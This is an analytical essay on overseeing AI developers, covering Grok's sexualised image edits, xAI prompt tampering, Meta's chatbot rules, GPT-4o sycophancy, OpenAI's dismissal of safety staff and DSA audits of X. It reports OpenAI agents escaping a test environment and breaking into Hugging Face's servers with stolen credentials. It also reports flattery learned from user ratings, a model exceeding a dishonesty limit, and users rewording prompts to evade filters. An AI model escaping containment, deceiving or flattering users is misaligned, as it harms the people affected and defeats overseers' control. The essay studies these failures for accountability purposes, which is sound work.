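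The company also has to let the auditor in. The paper says xAI and Meta have dealt less consistently with outside assessors than OpenAI and Anthropic have. Brundage expects pressure to come from insurers, business customers and investors. Kahn adds that a listed AI company without auditors could face shareholder lawsuits if a failure brought down its share price, a point that now applies to SpaceX. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it might have to pay for, which may not include the distress of someone whose picture Grok has altered. Legislation could fill this gap. Illinois's audit requirement is the first in any American state, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

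### Platforms come second

Brundage and colleagues focus on developers because a safer model improves every product built on it. They leave out companies that only distribute other people's models, and say audits of particular uses will have to complement their scheme. The scheme leaves less uncovered when the developer also owns the platform, since an audit of the whole organisation would include the platform.

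The details still reflect the focus on developers. The paper lists dozens of kinds of material that an auditor might request, including system logs, monitoring tools and users' complaints, but none of it concerns how a social network recommends posts. The list is not meant to be complete, so an auditor could still ask X how many people had seen an image that Grok made. But an auditor who followed the list closely might learn a lot about why the filter failed without finding out much about how widely the image spread.

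Privileged access can also interfere with testing a platform. If the company knows which accounts belong to the auditor, it can treat them differently from everyone else's, which Brundage and colleagues acknowledge would undermine such tests. Testers may instead need ordinary accounts and legal protection if their work breaks the platform's terms of use.

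## The case for scrutiny the company does not hire, and for separating model from platform

Some critics think the problem begins when the company hires the auditor, so stricter rules for auditors would not satisfy them. Even an honest auditor is bound by a contract the company negotiated and works mostly from evidence the company supplied. These critics would rather rely on people who don't need the company's permission to investigate, such as public inspectors, researchers and journalists. A more drastic remedy would weaken or end the developer's control of the platform.

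### How a hired audit can mislead

Suppose SpaceX pays a reputable firm to test whether Grok helps people make biological weapons, and the firm works carefully and reports that Grok refuses. SpaceX can now truthfully tell advertisers that outside experts have audited Grok, even though nobody has examined what Grok's image tool does to photographs of real people. Some advertisers who would have asked about the image tool no longer will, which leaves them worse off than if there had been no audit.

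Verma and colleagues cite two accounting scholars on how audits produce confidence. Michael Power called auditing "an active process of making things auditable", and Brian Pentland wrote that it can bring management practices into "a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with". Auditors need records, so a company that documents its weapons tests well and its image tool badly makes the weapons tests much easier to audit. The company also decides whether to rehire the auditor the next year, and X has already changed the firm it hires for its DSA audit.

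The disclosures that Brundage and colleagues want from auditors would help, but the charge that audits give false assurance is partly about how readers understand them. A parent who sees only "independently audited" in an advertisement might still be misled, though an investor who reads the audit's scope on the first page may not be.

### Who controls the conditions of a test

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes two kinds of control over a test. Design authority means deciding what counts as harm, which tasks to set and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, funding and model access that the test depends on.

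They applied the distinction to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Teams that designed their own tests but didn't fully control the resources never achieved more than partial independence. Only two projects reached a high level of independence, one in Uganda with grant-funded computing and one in South Africa that mainly used its universities' own hardware. The researchers acknowledge that this result follows partly from how they define independence, and twelve cases is a small sample. None of the projects audited a platform owner.

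The distinction still applies to Grok. A hired auditor could write every question and yet depend on SpaceX for the logs, the model and permission to repeat the test after an update. Uninvited researchers can also depend on the developer. One African team tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their commercial APIs, partly on free credits from OpenAI. None of the twelve projects documented access to a model before its release.

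Adan and colleagues credit an earlier paper, *Outsider Oversight* (Raji and colleagues, 2022), with showing that model access, legal protection and institutional legitimacy determine who can carry out audits that matter. They also cite *AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane and colleagues, 2024) among studies that found that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections. On this view, an auditor who refuses the company's money removes one source of pressure but still needs another way to get the evidence.

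### Inspectors with legal powers

A public inspector can demand records that a hired auditor has to request. On 3 February 2026, French authorities searched X's Paris offices while investigating its handling of illegal content. X could not negotiate the scope of the search in a contract, and the investigators did not depend on X for future work. Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, argues that the power to compel disclosure and preserve evidence is key to enforcement. Branch works for Public Citizen, an American advocacy group that wants tougher action against Grok.

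Governments can also move quickly. In early January, India reportedly gave X 72 hours to explain what it had done about obscene images (Harrison Dupré, *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*). Britain's media regulator contacted X and xAI within days of the scandal breaking, and Malaysia and Indonesia imposed temporary bans. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the @grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. Branch attributes the change to international pressure, which fits the timing, although Apple was also privately pressing the company that month. The French search came too late to have caused the change, but it could help establish who knew what beforehand.

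One objection is that governments can't hire enough specialists, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors. But an inspectorate could hire outside experts for the technical work while keeping the legal powers and deciding the scope. The EU's AI Act has a related arrangement for some high-risk systems, in which member states designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to check documentation and test products. However, Verma and colleagues give examples such as facial recognition and automated grading rather than general chatbots.

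Political motives are a harder problem, because they can make inspectors too lenient as well as too harsh. Branch reports that the US Department of Energy piloted Grok at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, before finishing its own testing and impact assessment. Shortly after the image scandal, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks. Branch suspects the company's political connections helped. A government hostile to X's owner could also use a safety inspection to punish speech it dislikes, and Branch concedes that neither Malaysia nor Indonesia is a model liberal democracy.

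DiResta and Szóka (2026) warn in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* of the opposite abuse, in which talk of free speech obscures a company's responsibility for real harm. Courts and published reasons offer some protection against both abuses. Having several inspectors also helps, because a political quarrel with Musk in one capital would not easily explain investigations in London, Paris, Brussels and New Delhi.

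### Researchers and journalists

Testers the company did not hire don't need its permission, can publish whatever they find, and can report while a commissioned audit might still be at the contract stage. AI Forensics, a nonprofit, analysed 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January and found that 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger (Fortune, 2026). By 22 January, The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate had separately estimated that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

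The usual objection to outside scrutiny is that outsiders see too little. These researchers could count images because Grok had posted them on X. On 15 January, the day after X announced its restrictions, reporters found that the separate Grok app and website were still producing photorealistic nudes of real people. The researchers could not count those images or tell whether anyone at xAI had objected before the launch.

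Outside findings can still give people with more power a reason to act. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told PBS that legal protection would let researchers do more, especially with image models, where a test may produce illegal material. But even with strong protection, researchers would need a regulator or a court to get the company's internal messages.

### Two ways to separate model and platform

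Under full separation, SpaceX would have to sell either X or the business that builds Grok. X could then carry Grok under a contract, switch to another model or do without one.

The best argument for separating the model from the platform comes from the last week of December 2025. An independent X could have turned off Grok's image replies without shutting down the rest of the network. It would have had good reason to, because it would have faced the angry users and advertisers while some of the revenue from Grok went to another company. But Musk controlled both businesses, and he first responded publicly on 2 January, with a laughing emoji.

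A milder remedy would let X keep Grok but require X to offer rival models alongside it. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, already lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate. According to Constantin (2026), *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, the EU had not designated any by September 2026. Rival models would also help testers locate faults. If several models received the same request through the same interface and only Grok complied, the fault would probably lie in Grok's model or settings rather than in X's interface.

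But this kind of choice protects only the person who makes it. A woman can't choose which model a stranger uses on her photograph, and a stranger who wants to undress her in an image will pick a model that allows it. Perplexity, a rival bot, was already available on X in 2025, and that didn't make Grok any safer. A duty to offer alternatives might therefore do more against biased answers than against abusive images.

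Full separation would suit some companies better than others. SpaceX could sell X, but OpenAI has no separate platform to sell. The remedy also depends on distributors with different owners checking the developer, which Grok's other distributors have had chances to do.

### What Microsoft did with Grok 4

Microsoft is the best example of a distributor acting as a check. In May 2025 it began offering Grok 3 to business customers through its Azure cloud, hosting the model itself and billing for its use (Jackson, 2025, *Microsoft Adds Musk's Grok Models to Azure AI Foundry, Risks OpenAI's Disapproval*). It was preparing to add Grok 4 in July when Grok posted several pro-Hitler messages on X.

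xAI released Grok 4 days later anyway. Microsoft spent the month attacking the model to find its weaknesses, and one source described the early reports as "very ugly", according to Warren (2025), in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*. Instead of a general launch, Microsoft planned a private preview for a handful of customers.

This is what supporters of separation hope for, but Warren relies on unnamed sources and does not say that Microsoft published its results. Public alarm about Grok seems to have prompted the caution, since Microsoft had taken on Grok 3 quickly. Microsoft was also protecting business customers, who may care more about a model giving an embarrassing answer than about it altering a stranger's photograph.

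### What the app stores and suppliers did in January 2026

Senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until Musk dealt with the images. Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* contrasts the stores' delay with how quickly they removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. Apple later defended removing one of those apps, ICEBlock, as a safety measure, according to AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026). Whatever the reason for the removals, the stores were able to act quickly, and private gatekeepers may be as exposed to political pressure as public inspectors are.

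Both stores kept X and Grok, but Apple privately pressed for changes. In a letter to the senators dated 30 January, which NBC News later obtained, Apple said it had found that both apps violated its guidelines and had demanded a plan for better moderation. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". After another round, it accepted X's fixes but again rejected Grok's and warned that it might remove the app. It approved a later version. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* links these exchanges to the confusing series of restrictions that xAI announced that month.

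So a distributor with a different owner did force changes. But 9to5Mac notes that Apple acted only after complaints and press coverage, and it kept the threat secret while people were still using the app. NBC found that users could get around some of the restrictions by rewording their requests. Apple was also not a neutral examiner. Musk's companies had sued it in 2025 for allegedly suppressing apps like Grok, and they moved to drop the case only in September 2026, according to Bonk (2026), in *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit*. Removing Grok in January would have given them evidence to cite in court.

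Google had less excuse than Apple for leaving Grok in its store. *Apps like Grok are explicitly banned under Google's rules* argues that Google's published policies were clearer than Apple's, yet Google Play still offered Grok, rated suitable for teenagers. If Google pressed xAI privately, no account comparable to Apple's letter seems to have become public.

*The latest on Grok's gross AI deepfakes problem* reports that The Atlantic also questioned companies that supply xAI with infrastructure, including Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and Google, and none commented. This left the public with no evidence that any of these suppliers had used its leverage, though their silence doesn't prove that they did nothing, since Apple also declined to comment.

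The stores have also struggled with smaller apps that undress people in photographs. In November 2026 the senators wrote that such apps had earned more than $100 million, and that developers often added the banned feature in an update after passing review. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) also describes extensive advertising for these apps on Facebook and Instagram, despite Meta's ban. MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over 'nudify' apps on the App Store* (2026) reports that Apple disputes the senators' claims about its store. Apple tightened its rules in October. On 3 December both stores still offered Grok, as Sherman (2026) complains in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*.

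The advertisements complicate the case for separation, which would let X refuse Grok, though X would still need a reason to do so. Meta was promoting other companies' products and had no model of its own to defend, so it was free to refuse the advertisements, but it earned money from them. An independent X would also earn something from a popular chatbot, and Grok climbed the app-store rankings during the scandal, according to Molla.

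### Separation could scatter the evidence

An auditor tracing one harmful image would need records from both the developer and X. The developer's records would show which model and filter produced the image, and perhaps whether staff knew about the weakness. X's records would show who requested it, how many people saw it and when the first complaint arrived. Today SpaceX holds both. After a sale, the auditor would need two companies to cooperate, and each could blame the other or cite users' privacy as a reason not to share. Repairs might also slow down, which is the strongest point in favour of integration.

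In return, an auditor could check each company's records against the other's. If X had passed on 4,000 complaints about altered photographs and the developer reported twelve incidents, the auditor would know to ask about the difference. SpaceX can currently decide how to count both complaints and incidents. For the comparison to work, a law or contract would have to require both companies to keep compatible records, for example by preserving a shared identifier for each image, and to open them to the auditor.

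If the developer sold X, it would still be judging its own models, so someone else would have to examine how it tests them and approves releases. Public inspectors could do this without a sale if the law let them examine both the model and the platform.

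## How internal oversight performed at Grok, Meta AI and ChatGPT

Internal oversight at xAI, Meta and OpenAI repeatedly let harmful behaviour through, although the companies sometimes fixed it within hours. Most of what outsiders know comes from company apologies, a leaked rulebook, former employees and reporters' tests. This evidence is weighted towards failures because the news rarely covers launches that a company's own reviewers stopped. Outsiders can therefore use it to study how oversight fails, but not to estimate how often.

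### Changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation, had it show its reasoning, and found an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said an employee had made the change because "they thought it would help", and that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out. If that account is right, a single employee could shield the company's owner from criticism until the public noticed.

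In a similar incident in May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when people asked about baseball or a picture of a dog. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the @grok bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted the change had bypassed its review process for prompts.

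xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten the review and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders see one of the ways a company steers its chatbot, but there are others. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok still avoided its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training could have had that effect without leaving any trace in the published text.

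The new safeguards faced a harder test in July. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed the published prompt, telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Outsiders could at least see the new wording, which The Verge reported on 7 July. Late that night, xAI also updated the code behind the @grok bot. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI blamed the code update, which it said had brought back old instructions. Its staff found the harmful lines by experimenting with the instructions and watching how the replies changed, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to "keep it engaging". In threads that already contained hate speech, Grok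 joined in.

According to xAI, the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time and ran for 16 hours. Staff noticed the replies in the morning, but the bot kept posting until about 3 p.m. In one hour, it repeated a trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times, according to a letter to Musk from a bipartisan group of senators and two House members (U.S. Senate, 2025). The lawmakers asked what tests xAI ran before the May and July updates, whether those tests had shown any sign of antisemitism and, if so, why xAI had gone ahead. An auditor would need the same answers to tell whether the company had skipped the tests, designed them badly or ignored the results.

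### Grok 4 and the limit that did not bind

On 9 July, a day after the Hitler posts, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety report (a system card or model card), though it said it had tested the model internally. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, xAI and other developers had promised to be open about what their models could do and how they assessed the risks. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

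Users soon found two faults in Grok 4. When asked its surname, it searched the web and answered "MechaHitler". Testing before release could not easily have caught this, because the meme was only a day old. Grok 4 also tended to look up Musk's opinions, which a tester might well have noticed by asking a few political questions before the launch. xAI changed the system prompt to address both faults.

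xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the release. The company published its first risk framework at about the same time, including the 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, points out.

xAI printed the figure and released the model anyway. It argued that the result raised no serious concern because people would use the model for programming and not as a general assistant. This is a defensible reason for giving coding models a different limit, but xAI had not written one into its framework. The exception is also questionable, since xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes a model that edits files and runs code, and dishonesty could do real damage there.

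### The undressing of real people

People were asking Grok to undress women in photographs well before the scandal of December 2025. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that a worker on Grok's image generator often saw such requests from spring 2025 onward and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June 2025, a post on X about the problem drew more than 27 million views.

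X's safety teams also repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI. X's existing filters were poorly suited to the problem because they looked for child abuse material by comparing images with a database of known illegal ones, which would not include a picture Grok had just altered.

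xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, contrasts this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly Grok users at the end of the year, and adds that X's yearly risk reports never mentioned Grok. The headcount leaves some people out, however. That team dealt with major dangers such as cyberweapons, while X had its own safety staff and a few senior leaders handled product safety and the model's behaviour. Three of those leaders announced their departures in early December, the same month that xAI built image editing into X.

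Meanwhile, the company was trying hard to increase use. Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. The Post also obtained instructions telling Grok's companion characters, which users talk to as they would to a friend or partner, to use emotion to hold people's attention. Siddiqui and colleagues rely on company documents and more than half a dozen former X and xAI employees, some of them anonymous. Neither company answered their detailed questions. The warnings themselves would show how specific the safety teams were and who read them.

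On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted about fourteen times as many images in the next nine days as in the previous nine, according to figures from Conger and colleagues. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

X's first restriction, on 8 January, limited image generation by the @grok account to paying users. Futurism (2026) reported that paying users could still undress people in images, and that the web version of Grok still produced such images for free. X announced a broader ban the next week, but the Post found that Americans could still make the images in the Grok app, because the company had promised to block them there only where they were illegal.

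Musk said that Grok refused illegal requests and that the company would immediately fix any failure caused by "adversarial hacking" of its prompts. But many users had simply asked Grok to remove someone's clothes.

The fixes remained incomplete for months. After X announced its new limits, nine Reuters reporters tried dozens of prompts and found that Grok still produced sexualised images, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026).

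In June 2026, Wired found that Grok was still hosting explicit fake images of famous women. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI deleted the images Wired had found. After five months of promises, the company had still not found images that a magazine could find from outside. Wired's finding concerns images that remained available, so it is only weak evidence of how readily Grok was making new ones by then.

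### Meta's approved rules on children

Whoever changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 evaded xAI's review, whereas Meta's review approved the harmful rules. Reuters obtained those rules, a document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to accept when building and training Meta's AI products. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters story that Global News carried in August 2025. They also let a bot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

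According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them, which it did only after Reuters sent questions. Stone also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to share the revised document.

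Senator Josh Hawley (2025) demanded that Meta preserve its records so that Congress could investigate. Senator Edward Markey, who had already written to Mark Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, took Meta's failure to revise the rules sooner as evidence that it had "no regard for child safety". The document alone does not prove that, because reviewers may have skimmed the passage, or each department may have assumed that another had checked it. In either case, several layers of review would still have failed on a question that required little technical expertise.

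Meta's chatbot rulebook would have been easy to audit, since anyone who read the section on children could have objected to it. Without the document, testers would have had to pose as children and guess whether a bad reply was a malfunction or company policy. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers before Reuters showed that the rules permitted it.

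### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI has given an unusually frank account of how its own process failed. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

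The problem began in training, when developers often score a chatbot's answers and adjust the model to produce more of the kind that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and several other changes had looked beneficial individually, but together they probably weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

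OpenAI then ran automated tests on the update. The results generally looked good, though none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small share of real users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to launch the update because the numbers favoured it and only a few people's impressions counted against it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

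By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that the update was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the user metrics look good.

This is OpenAI's own account of its mistake, and the testers might describe their doubts as stronger or weaker. An outside auditor might not have made a better decision with the same vague warning. But OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so an auditor could have asked why nobody tested for it before launch.

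### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Staff need to believe that they won't lose their jobs for raising doubts. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

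OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI did not say publicly what information was involved.

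The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang says she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

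Outsiders can't settle this without the investigation's findings. OpenAI is entitled to protect confidential information, and Wang's version of her case doesn't obviously involve METR. But the dismissals may have the same effect on other employees whoever is right. In a joint letter, the three said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up. They also feared that OpenAI would use the episode to end its work with METR or greatly reduce outside auditors' access. If staff now think a candid conversation with an auditor could end their careers, interviews will be less useful even where the auditor has a contractual right to hold them.

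OpenAI had reorganised its safety work a few months earlier. The technology news site CTech, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team days after disclosing the Hugging Face incident. The team had assessed the dangers of OpenAI's models and developed ways to reduce them. Other teams may have taken over this work, so the closure is weak evidence that OpenAI now tests less, but it makes it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible.

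### Quick repairs and unflattering disclosures

Defenders of company-led oversight can cite how quickly the companies made some of these repairs. xAI switched off the @grok bot within 16 hours of the faulty update in July 2025, and OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update within four days.

X was much slower to deal with the undressing of real people. Its first restriction came about seven months after the widely viewed post of June 2025. Some of the difference may be technical, since staff could trace the Hitler posts to a few lines of instructions, while image editing was a feature that many people used harmlessly. But X imposed at least partial limits within about two weeks once governments were threatening action. Most of the delay more likely happened because the company had less reason to hurry. The Hitler posts were an immediate embarrassment, whereas the image tool attracted users.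 Average daily downloads of the Grok app rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same period in December.

Companies have also published findings that made them look bad, which they would not have done if they were interested only in concealment. xAI disclosed the dishonesty score that exceeded its own limit and quoted the instructions that had caused Grok's misbehavior. OpenAI admitted that it had launched GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, and METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August 2026.

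xAI's reporting has become more thorough too. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) covers how often the model lies under pressure and how readily it flatters users. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* runs to about 40 pages, with sections on child safety and self-harm. After the image scandal, the company also advertised new safety jobs. These are real improvements, though Grok Code Fast 1 had already shown that xAI could measure a problem, publish the result and release the model regardless.

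### Which failures came from owning the platform

Most of these failures could have happened at any AI developer, but owning the platform made several of them worse.

| Failure | Why any developer might have it | What owning the platform added |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's "white genocide" replies | An employee can evade a weak review | The bot posted the replies in public threads |
| Grok's Hitler posts | An update can bring back old instructions | Grok copied the tone of X threads and posted into them |
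| Grok 4's late safety report | Google and OpenAI had also published reports late | Nothing obvious |
| Undressed photographs | Other image tools can produce them | Anyone with an X account could make and spread them |
| Meta's rules on children | Reviewers can approve bad rules | Meta put the bots in its own social apps |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Training can reward agreeable answers | ChatGPT supplied the ratings and the favourable trial |
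| OpenAI's dismissals | Any employer can dismiss safety staff | Nothing obvious |

Some of the effects in the last column come from putting a chatbot on a social network, whoever owns it. If an independent X had licensed Grok and given it the same instruction to match the tone of a thread, the Hitler posts would probably still have followed. Ownership affected who could remove the bot.

OpenAI's ownership of ChatGPT both contributed to the problem with GPT-4o and helped to solve it. A developer that only sold its model to other businesses might never have collected enough thumbs-up ratings to train on, and so avoided this mistake. But OpenAI watched the update in use over a weekend and could start withdrawing it on Monday without asking anyone's permission.

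Grok's undressing of real people in images is the clearest case of a failure that ownership made worse. It counts against the argument that an integrated company can respond faster because it sees both the model and how people use it. X's staff saw the danger but struggled to find the right people at xAI, even though the two companies shared an owner. They also could not refuse the image tool as an outside customer might, because their managers answered to that owner, who was promoting it.

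## Whether an auditor chosen and paid by the platform stays independent

If a company's own staff miss or tolerate failures like these, one remedy is to require the company to hire an outside auditor. Article 37 of the DSA already requires yearly outside audits of the largest platforms, and each company chooses and pays its own auditor. These audits are the best available evidence of whether a hired auditor will criticise its client. We can learn more from them about auditors than about Grok, because they examine platforms rather than AI models.

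### How a DSA audit works

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. Before hiring a firm, the platform must check that it is independent and competent. The firm cannot sell the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. A firm that audits the company's accounts may still do the DSA audit. The platform must not interfere with the auditor's methods or conclusions.

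The platform does, however, supply the targets it is audited against. Many DSA duties are vague, such as the duty to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" way, for which the Act sets no deadline. Each platform therefore sets its own targets, and the European Commission expects auditors to base their criteria on them. Suppose X decided that seven days was timely for a report of a sexualised image, and met that target. An auditor who thought seven days far too slow would be steered towards the middle of three grades.

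The auditor grades the platform on each obligation:

| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied |
| Positive with comments | It complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or suggests improvements |
| Negative | It did not comply |

The auditor needs "reasonable assurance" for any of these, which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level. An auditor who cannot reach it must explain why. A single negative conclusion also makes the auditor's overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one obligation gets the same overall opinion as one that fails forty.

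Auditors have more freedom on systemic risks. They must judge whether the platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its countermeasures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The platform then publishes the audit with a reply, in which it adopts each recommendation or justifies refusing it.

### FTI's audit of X in 2024

X's first auditor was the advisory firm FTI Consulting, whose *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* covers the year to 23 August 2024. FTI found that X met many of its duties, such as having people review users' complaints, but gave negative conclusions on two central provisions about systemic risk.

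The first requires a platform to examine how its own features, including its recommendation algorithms, affect the risks. FTI saw no evidence that X had done this robustly. For example, X has a policy, called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X treated the policy purely as a safeguard, but FTI wanted X to consider whether leaving the posts up also created risks.

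The second provision requires platforms to reduce the risks they find. X's *Audit Implementation Report*, its reply to FTI, reproduces the auditor's criticism that X judged its safeguards by how much bad content its own systems missed and users reported. FTI found no other measure, so X could not show that its safeguards worked. FTI also recommended that X look for ways to detect and label generated or manipulated images, 16 months before the scandal over Grok's undressing of real people. Labels would not have stopped Grok from making those images, but the work might have made X take the risk of synthetic images more seriously.

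X accepted some of FTI's smaller recommendations. It repaired a confusing contact page and promised to publish the grounds for users' complaints. It refused to implement any of the recommendations on the two risk provisions, and wrote "Not applicable" in the part of the form for alternative measures. X argued that the Commission was already investigating its compliance and might reach a different view from FTI.

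X also rejected FTI's call for stronger age checks, partly because the DSA does not require the technical standard that FTI cited. This objection had some merit. FTI itself acknowledged that the DSA does not oblige platforms to collect extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. But the dispute shows why benchmarks matter, since an auditor who accepted X's view of adequate age checks would have had little to criticise.

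### BDO's audit of X in 2025

For the next audit, X hired the British accounting firm BDO. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 and lists 75 requirements. BDO gave favourable conclusions on 51. For another 14, X reported that nothing had happened to trigger the requirement, so BDO checked only whether X had a suitable procedure. BDO reached no conclusion on the remaining ten, all of which the Commission was investigating.

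Those ten include risk assessment, risk mitigation, deceptive design, the public advertisement database, and researchers' access to public data. BDO said it had not seen enough of the reasoning behind the Commission's investigations to identify everything that might put X in breach, so it could not design proper tests.

In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, John Albert of the University of Amsterdam traces this approach to the European Contact Group, an accounting-industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. He writes that the group advises auditors to often withhold a conclusion when the Commission is investigating the same obligation. FTI did not follow this advice. Albert adds that the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts that withholding conclusions for this reason has a sound legal basis.

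The advice has some logic, because the Commission may hold internal emails that the auditor has never seen. But that is a better reason not to clear a company than not to report a failure that is plain from the company's own records. Following the advice also means that the audit doesn't judge the obligations where there is most reason to suspect a breach. X benefited twice from the same investigation. X cited it when refusing FTI's recommendations, and BDO then cited it as the reason for not judging the same provisions.

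### Why BDO's overall opinion was still negative

BDO gave X an overall opinion of "'Negative' (Qualified)", although it reached no negative conclusion on any individual provision. BDO explained that the overall opinion was negative because ten provisions were untested, and that it would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

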